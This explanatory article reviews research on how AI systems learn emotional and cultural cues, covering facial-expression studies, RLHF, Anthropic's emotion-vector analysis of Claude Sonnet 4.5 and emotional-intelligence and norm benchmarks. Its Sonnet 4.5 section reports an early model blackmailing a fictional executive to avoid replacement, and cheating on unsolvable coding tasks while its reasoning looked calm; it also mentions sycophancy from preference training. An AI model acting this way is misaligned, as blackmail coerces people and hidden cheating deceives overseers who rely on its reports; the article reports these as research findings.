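# How AI systems learn emotional and cultural cues from people, and how well that learning generalises

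## What would it mean for a machine to learn an emotional or cultural cue?

People judge what others feel, and how to behave towards them, from small signs such as a word, a pause or the objects in a room. They learn most of the rules for reading these signs from the people around them, usually without being told them. AI systems now make similar judgements when chatbots answer people in distress or other software classifies faces and voices. These systems also learn from people, through what they write, how they rate a system's output and how they behave on camera. What a system can learn this way depends partly on how far people agree about the signs, which psychologists have argued about for more than half a century.

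East Asian viewers tend to associate a scene with white lanterns with mourning, because white lanterns belong to funeral rites, while viewers from elsewhere may find it tranquil or even festive. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce CEDAR, a test of AI models built from situations that evoke different emotions in different cultures.

The lanterns are an **emotional cue**, something observable (a word, tone, expression, gesture or situation) that people use to judge what someone feels. The rule linking white lanterns to a death is a **cultural heuristic**, a group's rule of thumb, seldom stated, for reading a social situation or acting in it. Batja Mesquita, a psychologist who grew up in the Netherlands, describes another in an interview with Naudet (2026), *Do Our Emotions Have a Culture?* When she moved to the United States, people praised and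 thanked her constantly, which made her uneasy. She explains that Americans want to make each other feel special. The Dutch assume that nobody is more special than anybody else, so praise embarrasses them and they have no set way to respond.

A **display rule** is a group's norm about which emotions to show, to whom and how strongly. The American psychologist Paul Ekman coined the term. He writes in *Are facial expressions universal or culturally specific?* that such a rule can require people to suppress, weaken, exaggerate or mask an expression. At a funeral, one family may expect loud weeping and another composure, though both grieve equally.

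A machine need not feel anything to learn cues and rules like these. Experiments mostly test behaviour, by checking whether a system judges cases it did not meet during training as members of the group would. A good test also changes the detail that matters, such as the colour of a lantern. Red lanterns suggest a festival to Chinese viewers, so a system that outputs "mourning" for lanterns of any colour has learned a word association instead of the rule.

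### How far people share emotional cues

If everyone expressed and read feelings alike, examples from one country could train a system for all countries. Ekman's early work gave some support to the idea that people do. Ekman (1993) recounts that he and Carroll Izard each found that people in Western and Eastern literate societies largely agreed on which emotion word fitted a photographed face. But these people had seen some of the same mass media and could have learned one another's expressions from it.

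*Pan-Cultural Elements in Facial Displays of Emotion* (Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen, 1969) compared literate and preliterate observers. Both groups chose the predicted emotions, but the literate observers did so more consistently. Agreement also varied between samples. The textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces results in which 82 per cent of one sample called the sad face sad, while the most common answer in another sample was anger, at 56 per cent.

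In *Constants across Cultures in the Face and Emotion*, Ekman and Friesen (1971) then replaced the list of emotion words with a story. Members of the Fore, a relatively isolated people in the New Guinea highlands, heard the story and picked the face that suited it from three. The sample was 189 adults and 130 children, according to *Ekman & Friesen (1971) Critique*, a university blog post. Most adults picked the predicted face for all six emotions Ekman studied: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust.

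Ekman also ran the test in reverse. Nine Fore participants posed the face they would make in various emotional stories, and 34 American students guessed the emotion from videotape, choosing from six words. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports scores of 73 per cent for happiness, 68 for sadness, 51 for anger and 46 for disgust, but only 27 for surprise and 18 for fear. Random guessing would score about 17 per cent.

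*On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of existing studies, found that people everywhere recognised emotions at better than chance, and did better still with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. The notes to Barrett's *How Emotions Are Made*, under "Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples", give the totals as 87 articles and over 22,000 participants, with agreement of just under 80 per cent on faces from the judge's own culture and 68 per cent on faces from others. The gap was smaller where groups had more contact with each other. Minorities were also better at reading majority faces than the reverse, as one would expect if exposure teaches the skill. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (2020), a meta-analysis of 37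 studies, found a similar pattern for voices, with recognition above chance across cultures and higher accuracy within them.

This kind of own-group advantage is hard to measure accurately because if one country's actors pose clearer expressions, their compatriots will look like better judges. In a fair comparison, every group judges every group's expressions, and the expressions from each group are equally clear.

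All of this evidence concerns how people label faces, most of them posed. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and her co-authors asked how people move their faces when something actually happens to them, drawing on a meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. The correlation between the intensity of the face and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31. Most studies did not report how often the same face appeared without the emotion, so nobody knows how often people scowl from concentration or confusion rather than anger.

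There is also counter-evidence on labelling. The textbook chapter *Anger* describes a study by Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) that asked people to pick the angry face from an array. The scowl was the choice of 91 per cent of Spaniards but 7 per cent of Trobriand Islanders, of Papua New Guinea. The Islanders most often chose the wide-eyed gasp (30 per cent), which Ekman's scheme assigns to fear.

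Ekman's side replies that Darwin, whom Ekman followed, claimed universality only for a particular set of expressions. Display rules can also explain much of the 22 per cent. For example, an angry employee who smiles at the boss is still angry, and the smile is what the theory predicts. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because display rules can explain away any face unless a researcher says beforehand which rule applies to whom. Barrett and colleagues accept that faces carry meaning, but argue that the meaning varies much more with context than the textbook pictures suggest. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fairly points out that each camp has spent much of its effort refuting an extreme position.

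Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used machine learning to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. English-speaking raters in India first labelled 186,744 clips, each one to three seconds long, as Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* reports. A neural network trained on these ratings assigned 16 expression labels, and a separate network sorted 3 million videos into 653 social contexts. Faces labelled "awe" were associated with fireworks, "triumph" with sport and "amusement" with practical jokes.

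The team then compared the whole pattern of associations across 12 regions and found it 70 per cent preserved. Because the context network had access to the faces and might have inferred the context from them, the team repeated the analysis on another 3 million videos, taking contexts only from titles and descriptions. The pattern held, though somewhat more weakly. Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, stress that the associations also varied by up to 30 per cent, and that neighbouring regions resembled each other more than distant ones.

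Barrett objected that the raters all came from one culture and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist who reviewed the paper, added that no expression maps one-to-one onto an emotion. Cowen agreed that the study could not show what anyone felt. The objection to the raters weakens the finding less than it may seem to, because the network applied the same labels to every region, and biased labels cannot easily produce the same link between faces and fireworks in Brazil and in Japan. But an expression that the Indian raters had no label for would not show up, and the study would then overstate how much the regions have in common.

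Later studies have worked on how to measure what expressions mean. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Brooks, Kim and colleagues had 5,833 people in six countries imitate faces from 4,659 photographs and rate their meaning in their own languages. A network trained on the imitations, and set up to ignore physical appearance and context, found 28 separate dimensions of meaning. Several of the researchers work at Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) used people's reactions to 2,185 evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements had largely the same meaning in each place, but many Japanese expressions were subtler, much as a display rule would predict.

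That study also suggests how the 22 per cent and the 70 per cent can both be right. The average feeling that a video evoked was highly predictable from the average facial response to it, but individuals varied a great deal. Faces at weddings can therefore form a stable pattern across millions of people even if one guest's face is a poor guide to that guest's mood. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that, of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable facial expressions.

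A face therefore gives a system real but weak information, which the system needs the situation to interpret. For some emotions, the situation may provide nearly all the information. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* notes that jealousy, envy and regret appear to have no distinctive expression. The meaning of a white lantern also comes from culture rather than evolution. Children and machines both have to learn cues like these.

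### What counts as the right answer

Every test of such learning needs a **ground truth**, the answer the test counts as correct. A label such as "happy" can stand for what a person felt, what the person showed, or what most observers guessed, and these can easily differ. Winning judo fighters presumably feel happy, but in two field studies that Barrett and colleagues describe, only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other produced the broad, eye-wrinkling smile that many psychologists take as the mark of real happiness. Whether a winner was facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he reported being, so a system trained on those smiles would learn something about how people greet an audience.

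No known pattern in the body or brain reliably distinguishes one emotion from the others. In anger, for example, the electrical conductance of the skin may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore rely on human judgement, which may be the participant's own report, the scientist's assumption about what a snake or a sad film evokes, or the votes of onlookers. As Barrett and colleagues point out, the accuracy reported in papers is then agreement between judges.

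For text, the usual ground truth is the majority judgement of human annotators. Dai and colleagues gave each item to at least five native speakers and took the majority answer. One item describes relatives who greet each other with cheek-to-cheek kisses and asks how "you" feel. The label is happiness in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, and embarrassment in Chinese and Japanese. It records how most annotators imagined they would feel, but doesn't show how many disagreed. If three of five annotators choose embarrassment and two choose happiness, a model that answers "happiness" scores zero, the same as one that answers "disgust".

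Whether it is enough for a model to match people's consensus depends on what the system is for. A cultural heuristic exists only because a group shares it, so if the question is whether a remark will seem rude in Osaka, the consensus of people in Osaka is close to the correct answer. A private feeling doesn't depend on agreement in this way. Most onlookers can be wrong about how a smiling widow feels, and a model that matches their guess perfectly will be wrong too.

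### Three ways a system can learn from people

A language model is a large neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. In training, it processes an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make what the writer wrote next slightly more probable. Suppose many stories mention white lanterns near coffins, incense and lowered voices. A network that captures this connection predicts such stories better, so training reinforces it, even if no sentence states the connection.

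The material a model learns from has gaps because people write down what is surprising or worth telling more often than what everyone around them already knows, and some groups write far more of the available text than others. The model also learns how people describe feelings, which may differ from how they behave when they have them.

In **fine-tuning**, developers continue the same process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which a counsellor answers well. This shifts the model's behaviour using a small fraction of the computation needed for the original training. The choice of examples determines which group's manners the model moves towards.

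A model can learn emotional and cultural cues from how people judge its responses. People may rate a response, choose between two, or react as the conversation goes on, by thanking the system, correcting it or leaving. Because human reactions are slow and expensive to collect, some researchers use a **simulated user**, a language model that plays a person in conversation and reports how that person feels.

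The commonest method works with comparisons. People see two responses, A and B, and pick the better one. From many such choices, developers train a **reward model**, which gives any response a score, r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

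The sigmoid turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Say a user mentions passing an exam. Response A praises her lavishly and response B congratulates her in a few plain words. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a rater prefers A. When a rater picks A, training widens the difference slightly. When a rater picks B, which had only a 27 per cent chance, training narrows the difference, and the correction is nearly three times as large. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

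**Preference training** then adjusts the language model towards responses that are rated higher by people, or by a reward model that approximates their ratings. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model generates responses and training strengthens the tendencies that produced the high-scoring ones.

When raters follow different heuristics, the formula fits one difference in score to their pooled choices. If 90 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of an equally large second group prefer the lavish praise, it wins 60 per cent of comparisons overall, and the best-fitting difference in score is about 0.4. Unless the reward model has information about who is asking, it will rank lavish praise higher for everybody, including the group in which 70 per cent prefer the alternative. Raters may also approve of replies that don't serve their interests,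 so this sort of training can produce **sycophancy**, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

**Observing behaviour.** A system can also learn from what people do, without asking their opinion. It can observe how long they wait before refusing a second helping, how close they stand and who speaks first. The simplest method copies the behaviour. A more ambitious one, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the rewards that would explain it. Observation catches habits that people never wrote down because they could not put them into words. However, the same action can have different motives. A guest who leaves food on the plate may be full, may dislike the dish, or may be following a custom in which an empty plate insults the host.

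Real systems combine these methods. A typical chatbot is trained first by text prediction, then by fine-tuning, then by preference training, and its makers often cannot tell at which stage it learned a particular tactful behaviour.

### Four tests of generalisation

**Generalisation** is performance on cases that differ from the training cases. Cases can differ in several ways, and a system's success with one kind of difference is only weak evidence that it will succeed with others.

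The easiest test is a *new situation* of a familiar kind. A model that interprets white lanterns correctly may or may not do the same for the white envelope of money that Chinese mourners give at funerals. If the "new" item, or something close to it, was in the training text, a good score is evidence only of memory.

Recognising cues in conversation is a different task from recognising them in a written test. A test item consists of a few sentences of relevant facts, one question and often a list of possible answers. In conversation, the system has to notice a cue without being prompted and then respond to it. The cue may be a reply that is shorter than the last one, and it may arrive twenty messages after the fact that explains it. The system's response then affects what the other person says next, so an early misreading can spoil the rest of the conversation.

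A test on *other populations* keeps the situation the same and changes the people. Translating the test is not enough, because a faithful Japanese version of an English item may have a different right answer, and a model can be fluent in a language while still applying another country's heuristics. A single language can also span many cultures, as Arabic and Spanish do across about twenty countries each. Researchers sometimes try to shift a model with **persona prompting**, which instructs it to answer as a member of a named group. They then have to check whether its answers match those of real members or a stereotype of them.

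*Other media* means moving from text to faces, voices or video. A novelist who writes "she paused before answering" has already done the hardest part, which is noticing the pause and marking it as significant. A system that works from a recording has to find the pause itself, distinguish it from a gap caused by a poor connection, and judge whether it is long for this speaker and this language.

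## What do language models learn about emotions and social norms from human text?

Language models do best with emotional cues that a writer has put into words. Models from 2024 and 2025 outscored the average person on several written tests of emotional and social judgement, and outscored nearly everyone on one of them. Researchers have also studied the internal workings of one model to find out what it learned about emotions from text.

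### Why predicting text rewards tracking feelings

Suppose a woman in a story reads a letter, folds it small and puts it away before her husband comes in. He asks about her day. To assign a high probability to "Fine", followed by a change of subject, a network needs some internal quantity that represents her unstated mood, so training tends to reinforce one. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler examples. A frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one.

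A language model can predict text better by learning word associations, such as raising the probability of "sad" whenever "funeral" appears, so researchers have to test whether it has learned anything beyond them.

Later training teaches the model to produce the lines of one character, a helpful AI assistant. Developers can describe how this character should behave but can't cover every situation, and the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people from text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research for general readers, compares the model to a method actor whose idea of a character's feelings affects the performance.

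### Emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and his co-authors at Anthropic studied their company's Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most capable models at the time. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. The team wanted to know whether particular patterns in these numbers stood for particular emotions.

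They started from 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character felt that emotion, about 205,000 stories in all. The team then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, skipping the first 49 word fragments of each story because the emotion might not yet be apparent. A subtraction gave an **emotion vector** for each word:

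emotion vector = average activations in stories about this emotion − average activations across all the emotions

If the activations were only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) in sad stories and (1, 1) overall, the vector for sadness would be the difference, (2, 0). The second number would be 0 because sadness doesn't change it. The team also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. They could then measure how far the activations for any new text pointed in the direction of "sad" or "afraid".

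Because the model had written the stories, the vectors might have captured only patterns in its own fiction, so the team also ran the model on large collections of other documents. The passages that activated each vector most strongly illustrated the right emotion. The vectors also made fitting words more probable; the "desperate" vector, for example, raised the probability of "urgent" and "bankrupt". But a network that had learned only word associations might produce both results.

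The next test used 12 messages that suggested an emotion without naming it. In one, a user's daughter had just taken her first steps. In another, a dog had died that morning after fourteen years, and the owner didn't know what to do with the dog's things. The readings just before the model's reply generally matched the intended emotion. But phrases like "passed away" often appear in writing about grief, so word association could still explain part of the result.

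A stricter test changed a single digit in a message from a user who reports feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The dose was either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which can kill. The model's early layers showed no clear difference between the two messages, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, especially just before the reply. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the vector was responding to the danger rather than the user's tone.

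Earlier context mattered too. In another pair of messages, a user planned an anniversary party, described identically in both, but the marriage had been going well in one and badly in the other. The "happy" reading before the reply was much higher when the marriage had been going well.

The similarities between the vectors also roughly matched the similarities people see between emotions. The main dimension along which the vectors differed correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of how intense it is. The team did not find this surprising, because a much simpler analysis of the emotion words might show the same structure.

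#### Whose emotion the model represents

In a conversation, the model has to track two people's feelings separately. Researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and assigned each an emotion at random, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly unrelated set for the other party's. The directions were much the same whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and the pattern held when the speakers were relabelled "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore seems to represent the assistant's emotions in the same way as any other character's.

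Eight further messages needed a reply with a different emotional tone from the user's own. In one, a user had put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency on a colleague's recommendation. Readings at the end of the user's message were almost uncorrelated with readings just before the reply (0.11). The later readings correlated more strongly with the emotional content of the reply (0.87) than the earlier ones did (0.59). In all eight cases the "loving" vector rose before the model answered, even when the user had just called its last response useless.

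The team found no sign of a lasting mood. The vectors mostly reflected whatever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and when the assistant told a story, they reflected the characters' emotions. The researchers also trained a separate detector for emotions that a character has but doesn't show. On new dialogues of the kind it was trained on, it identified the hidden emotion from 15 possibilities 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The team suspected that the detector had learned quirks of its training dialogues, which a test on similar dialogues could not have revealed.

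#### Strengthening the vectors

A vector might track an emotion without affecting the model's behaviour. To test for an effect, the team added multiples of a vector to the model's activations, a technique called **steering**. In one experiment, the model repeatedly chose between two activities from a set of 64, and the team converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. For comparison, the scores for being trusted with something important and formatting data into tables differed by about 1,100 points.

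In another experiment, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs, though the released version rarely does so. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made blackmail more frequent, and strengthening the "calm" vector made it less frequent.

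The same two vectors affected how much the model cheated on programming tasks that had no honest solution. Strengthening "desperate" made it cheat more, in some cases while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, with no emotional cues.

Anthropic reports that the emotion vectors come from the original training on text, while later training changes how readily they activate. In Sonnet 4.5, later training increased the activation of "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and decreased the activation of high-intensity emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". So the assistant's subdued manner comes partly from its developers' choices, although the range of emotions it draws on came from people's writing.

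Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour modelled on that of emotional people and driven by these internal concepts. They stress that the term does not imply subjective experience, and none of this evidence shows that the model feels anything. It is strong evidence for a narrower claim, that training on text gave this model concepts of emotion that respond to the meaning of a situation and influence its behaviour. However, most of the controlled comparisons use a handful of messages that the researchers wrote themselves, in which the relevant facts are easy to find.

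### How models score on emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists use to measure what people know about emotions. The models, all since superseded, were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in separate conversations in December 2024 and January 2025. The human scores for comparison came from the studies in which the tests' designers first tried them out.

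| Test | Task | Basis for the correct answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | Expert judgement | 78% | 52% |
| STEU | Choose the emotion that a situation most likely causes | A theory of what causes each emotion | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Cue patterns from theory and research | 85% | 67% |
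| GECo Regulation | Choose two helpful thoughts after a setback at work | Lists of helpful and harmful strategies | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | Choose how to deal with an emotional colleague or client | A theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

The models averaged 81 per cent and the people 56 per cent. Even the weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76. The models also tended to solve the items that more people solved, which Schlegel and colleagues take as a sign that both may use the cues in the text similarly.

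The University of Geneva's press release *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* (2025) includes an item in the style of the STEM. A colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being praised for it. The options for Michael's most effective reaction are (a) arguing with the colleague, (b) talking to his superior, (c) silently resenting the colleague, or (d) stealing an idea back. The correct answer is (b).

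The words "stolen" and "unfairly" show that someone has wronged Michael, so he is probably angry. Silent resentment leaves him angry and changes nothing, and stealing an idea back repeats the offence. Almost any advice column or management handbook would warn against both, so a model trained on such writing can easily rule them out. The wording helps it choose between (a) and (b), because "argue" sounds hostile and "talk" sounds reasonable. Many sensible people would probably choose (a) if it were to speak privately to the colleague first.

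Someone who worked with Michael would also know things that the item leaves out, such as whether the colleague realised whose idea it was, whether the superior knew all along, and whether people in that office consider going to the boss about a colleague worse than taking credit for someone else's idea. The test-taker has to choose the best reaction knowing nothing else about Michael, and general knowledge is well suited to that task.

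#### The items that ChatGPT wrote

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, with answers. It had just taken the original tests, and the researchers had told it the correct answers to any questions it got wrong. To check for copying, they had 434 people rate how similar each of the 105 new scenarios was to each original. For 88 per cent of the new scenarios, no original scored 5 or more on a seven-point scale. The others mostly shared a topic with an original, such as a messy housemate or a fear of flying, but differed in the details.

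A further 467 people each took one original test and ChatGPT's version of it. They averaged 62 per cent on the originals and 63 per cent on the new versions, which the researchers found statistically equivalent. But on some tests the scores differed widely, in both directions. People scored 69 per cent on the original short STEM and 93 per cent on ChatGPT's version, which had many very easy items. On GEMOK-Blends, they scored 68 per cent on the original and 47 per cent on ChatGPT's version. ChatGPT had also decided which answers were correct, so when few people chose its answer, the item may have been hard or ChatGPT may have been wrong.

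People who did well on an original test tended to do well on the new version, with an average correlation of 0.46. This suggests that the two versions measure related skills, though the correlation was only 0.27 for GEMOK-Blends. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT can write a useful first draft of a test, but that designers still need to try the items out on people.

### Predicting what a group finds appropriate

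Emotional intelligence tests rely on experts or theories for their answers, but researchers can measure social norms more directly by asking members of a group what they find acceptable. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and every scenario received about 40 ratings.

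The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average American rating of each scenario five times, and averaged its replies. The estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the human averages and missed them by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants were further from the averages. Participants could give only whole-number ratings, but when the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates in the same way, the model was still more accurate than 553 of them. In August 2025, with the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7 per cent of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0 per cent.

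Strimling and colleagues argue that language alone carries enough information to learn a society's everyday norms, contrary to theories that such learning requires bodily experience of social life. Their result is good evidence against the strongest of those theories. It doesn't show that experience is unnecessary altogether, because people with bodies and social lives wrote the text that the models learned from.

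The largest mistakes include ratings of behaviour in churches and cinemas. People rated reading in church about 6.4, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. The researchers suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, whereas the model treated reading as a private activity that didn't belong in a service. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema two to three points too low. Mumbling is usually bad manners, but in a cinema it may be the most considerate way to talk. All four also rated kissing there too high, perhaps because films and novels often show people kissing in cinemas but rarely show it annoying others.

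The models' errors correlated with each other at 0.29 to 0.60, and Strimling and colleagues suggest that learning from text may have limits that all such models share. The mumbling and kissing errors fit that explanation better than the church error, because GPT-5 overrated reading in church. GPT-4.5 made its largest error by rating a wave to a friend in one's own room 4.7 points too low, which Claude Sonnet 4 almost entirely avoided. Some errors are therefore specific to particular models, and others may come from what people tend to write down.

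### Do high scores show understanding?

The models may have seen some of the material before. Psychologists published the STEM, the STEU and GEMOK-Blends years before these models existed, and Schlegel and colleagues link to complete online item lists for all three. The models' lead over people was 18 to 26 points on those tests and 30 points on both GECo tests, for which the paper links to no such list. If memory explained the scores, the lead should have been largest on the three tests with linked lists, so the result counts somewhat against memorisation, although the tests differ in other ways too. ChatGPT also wrote new items, which shows that it could do more than repeat the old ones, but not how it had solved them. To find that out, researchers need to test models on items that people wrote after the models' training ended.

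Memorisation is a less likely explanation of the norm results, because a model that had memorised the ratings would be unlikely to get the rating for reading in church wrong by almost four points. Comparable ratings have long been in print, though, since the survey extended a study from 1974.

A preference for mature and constructive answers could also account for much of a high score on GECo Regulation, where the correct options are thoughts like accepting a setback or planning what to do next, and the wrong ones include brooding and blaming. It would not explain the models' score of 75 per cent on GECo Management, where each of five styles of handling conflict, including avoiding it and insisting on one's own way, is correct in exactly four of the 20 items. A test-taker who always chose collaboration would score 20 per cent, so the models must have distinguished between situations, at least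 by the standards of the theory behind the test.

The figure of 56 per cent for people also needs care, because four of the five averages behind it come from students and university staff, mostly in their early twenties. British and American adults later took the original tests so that these could be compared with ChatGPT's items. They averaged 62 per cent, although two of the tests were short versions. Schlegel and colleagues also note that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and that answers that are right there may be wrong elsewhere. The American norm results have a similar limit. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) found that GPT-5 and three newer models estimated the differences in norms between 90 societies at less than half their measured size.

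#### The advantage of predicting an average

The norm study gave people and models different tasks. Participants rated how appropriate they found each behaviour, while the models estimated the participants' average rating. If three people rate a behaviour 2, 5 and 8, the average is 5, and a model that estimates 6 is closer to it than two of the three people. Those two people made no mistake, because they weren't asked to guess the average.

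In the published figures, a typical scenario had about 40 ratings and a standard error of 0.32, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person's rating is about 1.6 points from the average. A model's predictions could therefore all be a full point off and still be closer to the average than most participants' ratings.

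Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate how appropriate a behaviour is, they are reporting what they take to be the shared rule rather than their personal taste. Each rating is therefore an estimate of the same thing that the model estimates. This is plausible for shouting on a bus, but less so for kissing at the cinema, where people may know that others disagree with them. The researchers accept that a fairer comparison would ask people to predict the average too, and propose it as a next step.

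In the blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues that the comparison is instead biased in favour of people, because human opinion defines the right answers. This favours people as a group but gives a single person little advantage.

The emotional intelligence tests raise a related problem. If 56 per cent of people answered each question correctly, the average person would score 56 per cent, but a group that answered by majority vote would score 100. A real group would score lower because questions vary in difficulty. But a model trained on the writing of millions of people is in some ways more like the group than like one of its members. A score of 81 per cent shows that the models know more than the average test-taker, but not whether they know more than test-takers do collectively.

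Schlegel and colleagues argue that, in practice, the distinction matters little to someone who needs help, because people's emotional skills vary with mood and fatigue, whereas a model can apply what it knows every time. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the team's own account for general readers, adds that understanding what someone feels may be enough for many purposes, even if the system can't share the feeling. But a model may not act on what it knows, as Häggström points out about norms. For example, in runs where the early version of Sonnet 4.5 did not blackmail the executive, it typically reasoned that blackmail would be inappropriate, yet in other runs it did blackmail the executive.

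#### Reading one person

Predicting a consensus is also a different skill from reading a person. If individual Americans are typically 1.6 points from the average, a model that predicted every average exactly would still misjudge the typical American by 1.6 points. Some of that spread is careless or inconsistent rating, but some is real disagreement, which a better estimate of the average can't reduce. Similarly, a model may correctly predict what most experts would advise and still give Michael bad advice if his superior helped to steal the idea.

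Models can go beyond averages, however. The experiments on Sonnet 4.5 show that its activations change with the details of a message, even when the only difference is one digit in a dose. In another experiment, a text described two people with different emotions and then mentioned each of them again. At each mention, the vector for that person's emotion became active, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. These results suggest that a model can use details about a particular person when the text includes them. In conversation, people often leave such details out or reveal them gradually, and a model that falls back on what most people would feel may not detect that it has misjudged the person.

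## Does skill on written tests carry over to conversation?

A model can correctly name a person's feeling and still reply badly, just as a person can. Someone who hears that a friend's marriage is ending may understand the news but respond inappropriately, with a numbered list of coping strategies. Tests from 2026 suggest that recognising feelings and responding well are only loosely connected in language models, though the strength of the link depends on who judges the replies and how long they are allowed to be.

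### Recognising feelings and responding to them

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, measured both skills in the same nine models, all from 2025 and since superseded. Their test, FACET, has 480 items, each in Chinese and English. Experts set a correct answer for 300 of them. On these, the model has to name an openly expressed emotion, name a hidden one, predict how someone will feel, choose the best response to a social dilemma, or rate the severity of a psychological crisis. On the other 180, the model writes a reply to an upset user, and a judge compares replies from two models at a time on tone, empathy, naturalness, coping advice and skill at drawing the user out.

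The comparisons produce Elo ratings. A model's rating rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and it changes more when the result is unexpected. On the scale used in chess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three-quarters of the game points.

| Model | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, English | Dialogue Elo, Chinese (rank) | Dialogue Elo, English (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
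| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% | 57.4% | 1,088 (3) | 1,041 (7) |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 53.8% | 825 (9) | 949 (8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6% | 53.4% | 994 (7) | 1,079 (6) |
| Grok 4 | 57.5% | 47.1% | 975 (8) | 1,089 (4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9% | 44.0% | 1,054 (4) | 1,164 (2) |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 1,252 (1) | 1,080 (5) |
| Kimi-k2 | 51.8% | 46.9% | 1,214 (2) | 1,263 (1) |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.1% | 39.8% | 996 (6) | 891 (9) |
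| GLM-4.5 | 46.7% | 43.7% | 997 (5) | 1,150 (3) |

GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy in both Chinese and English, but it came last in Chinese dialogue and second to last in English dialogue. Kimi-k2 was much less accurate than GPT-5 but did far better in dialogue. In English, Kimi-k2's reply beat GPT-5's in nearly 99 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner.

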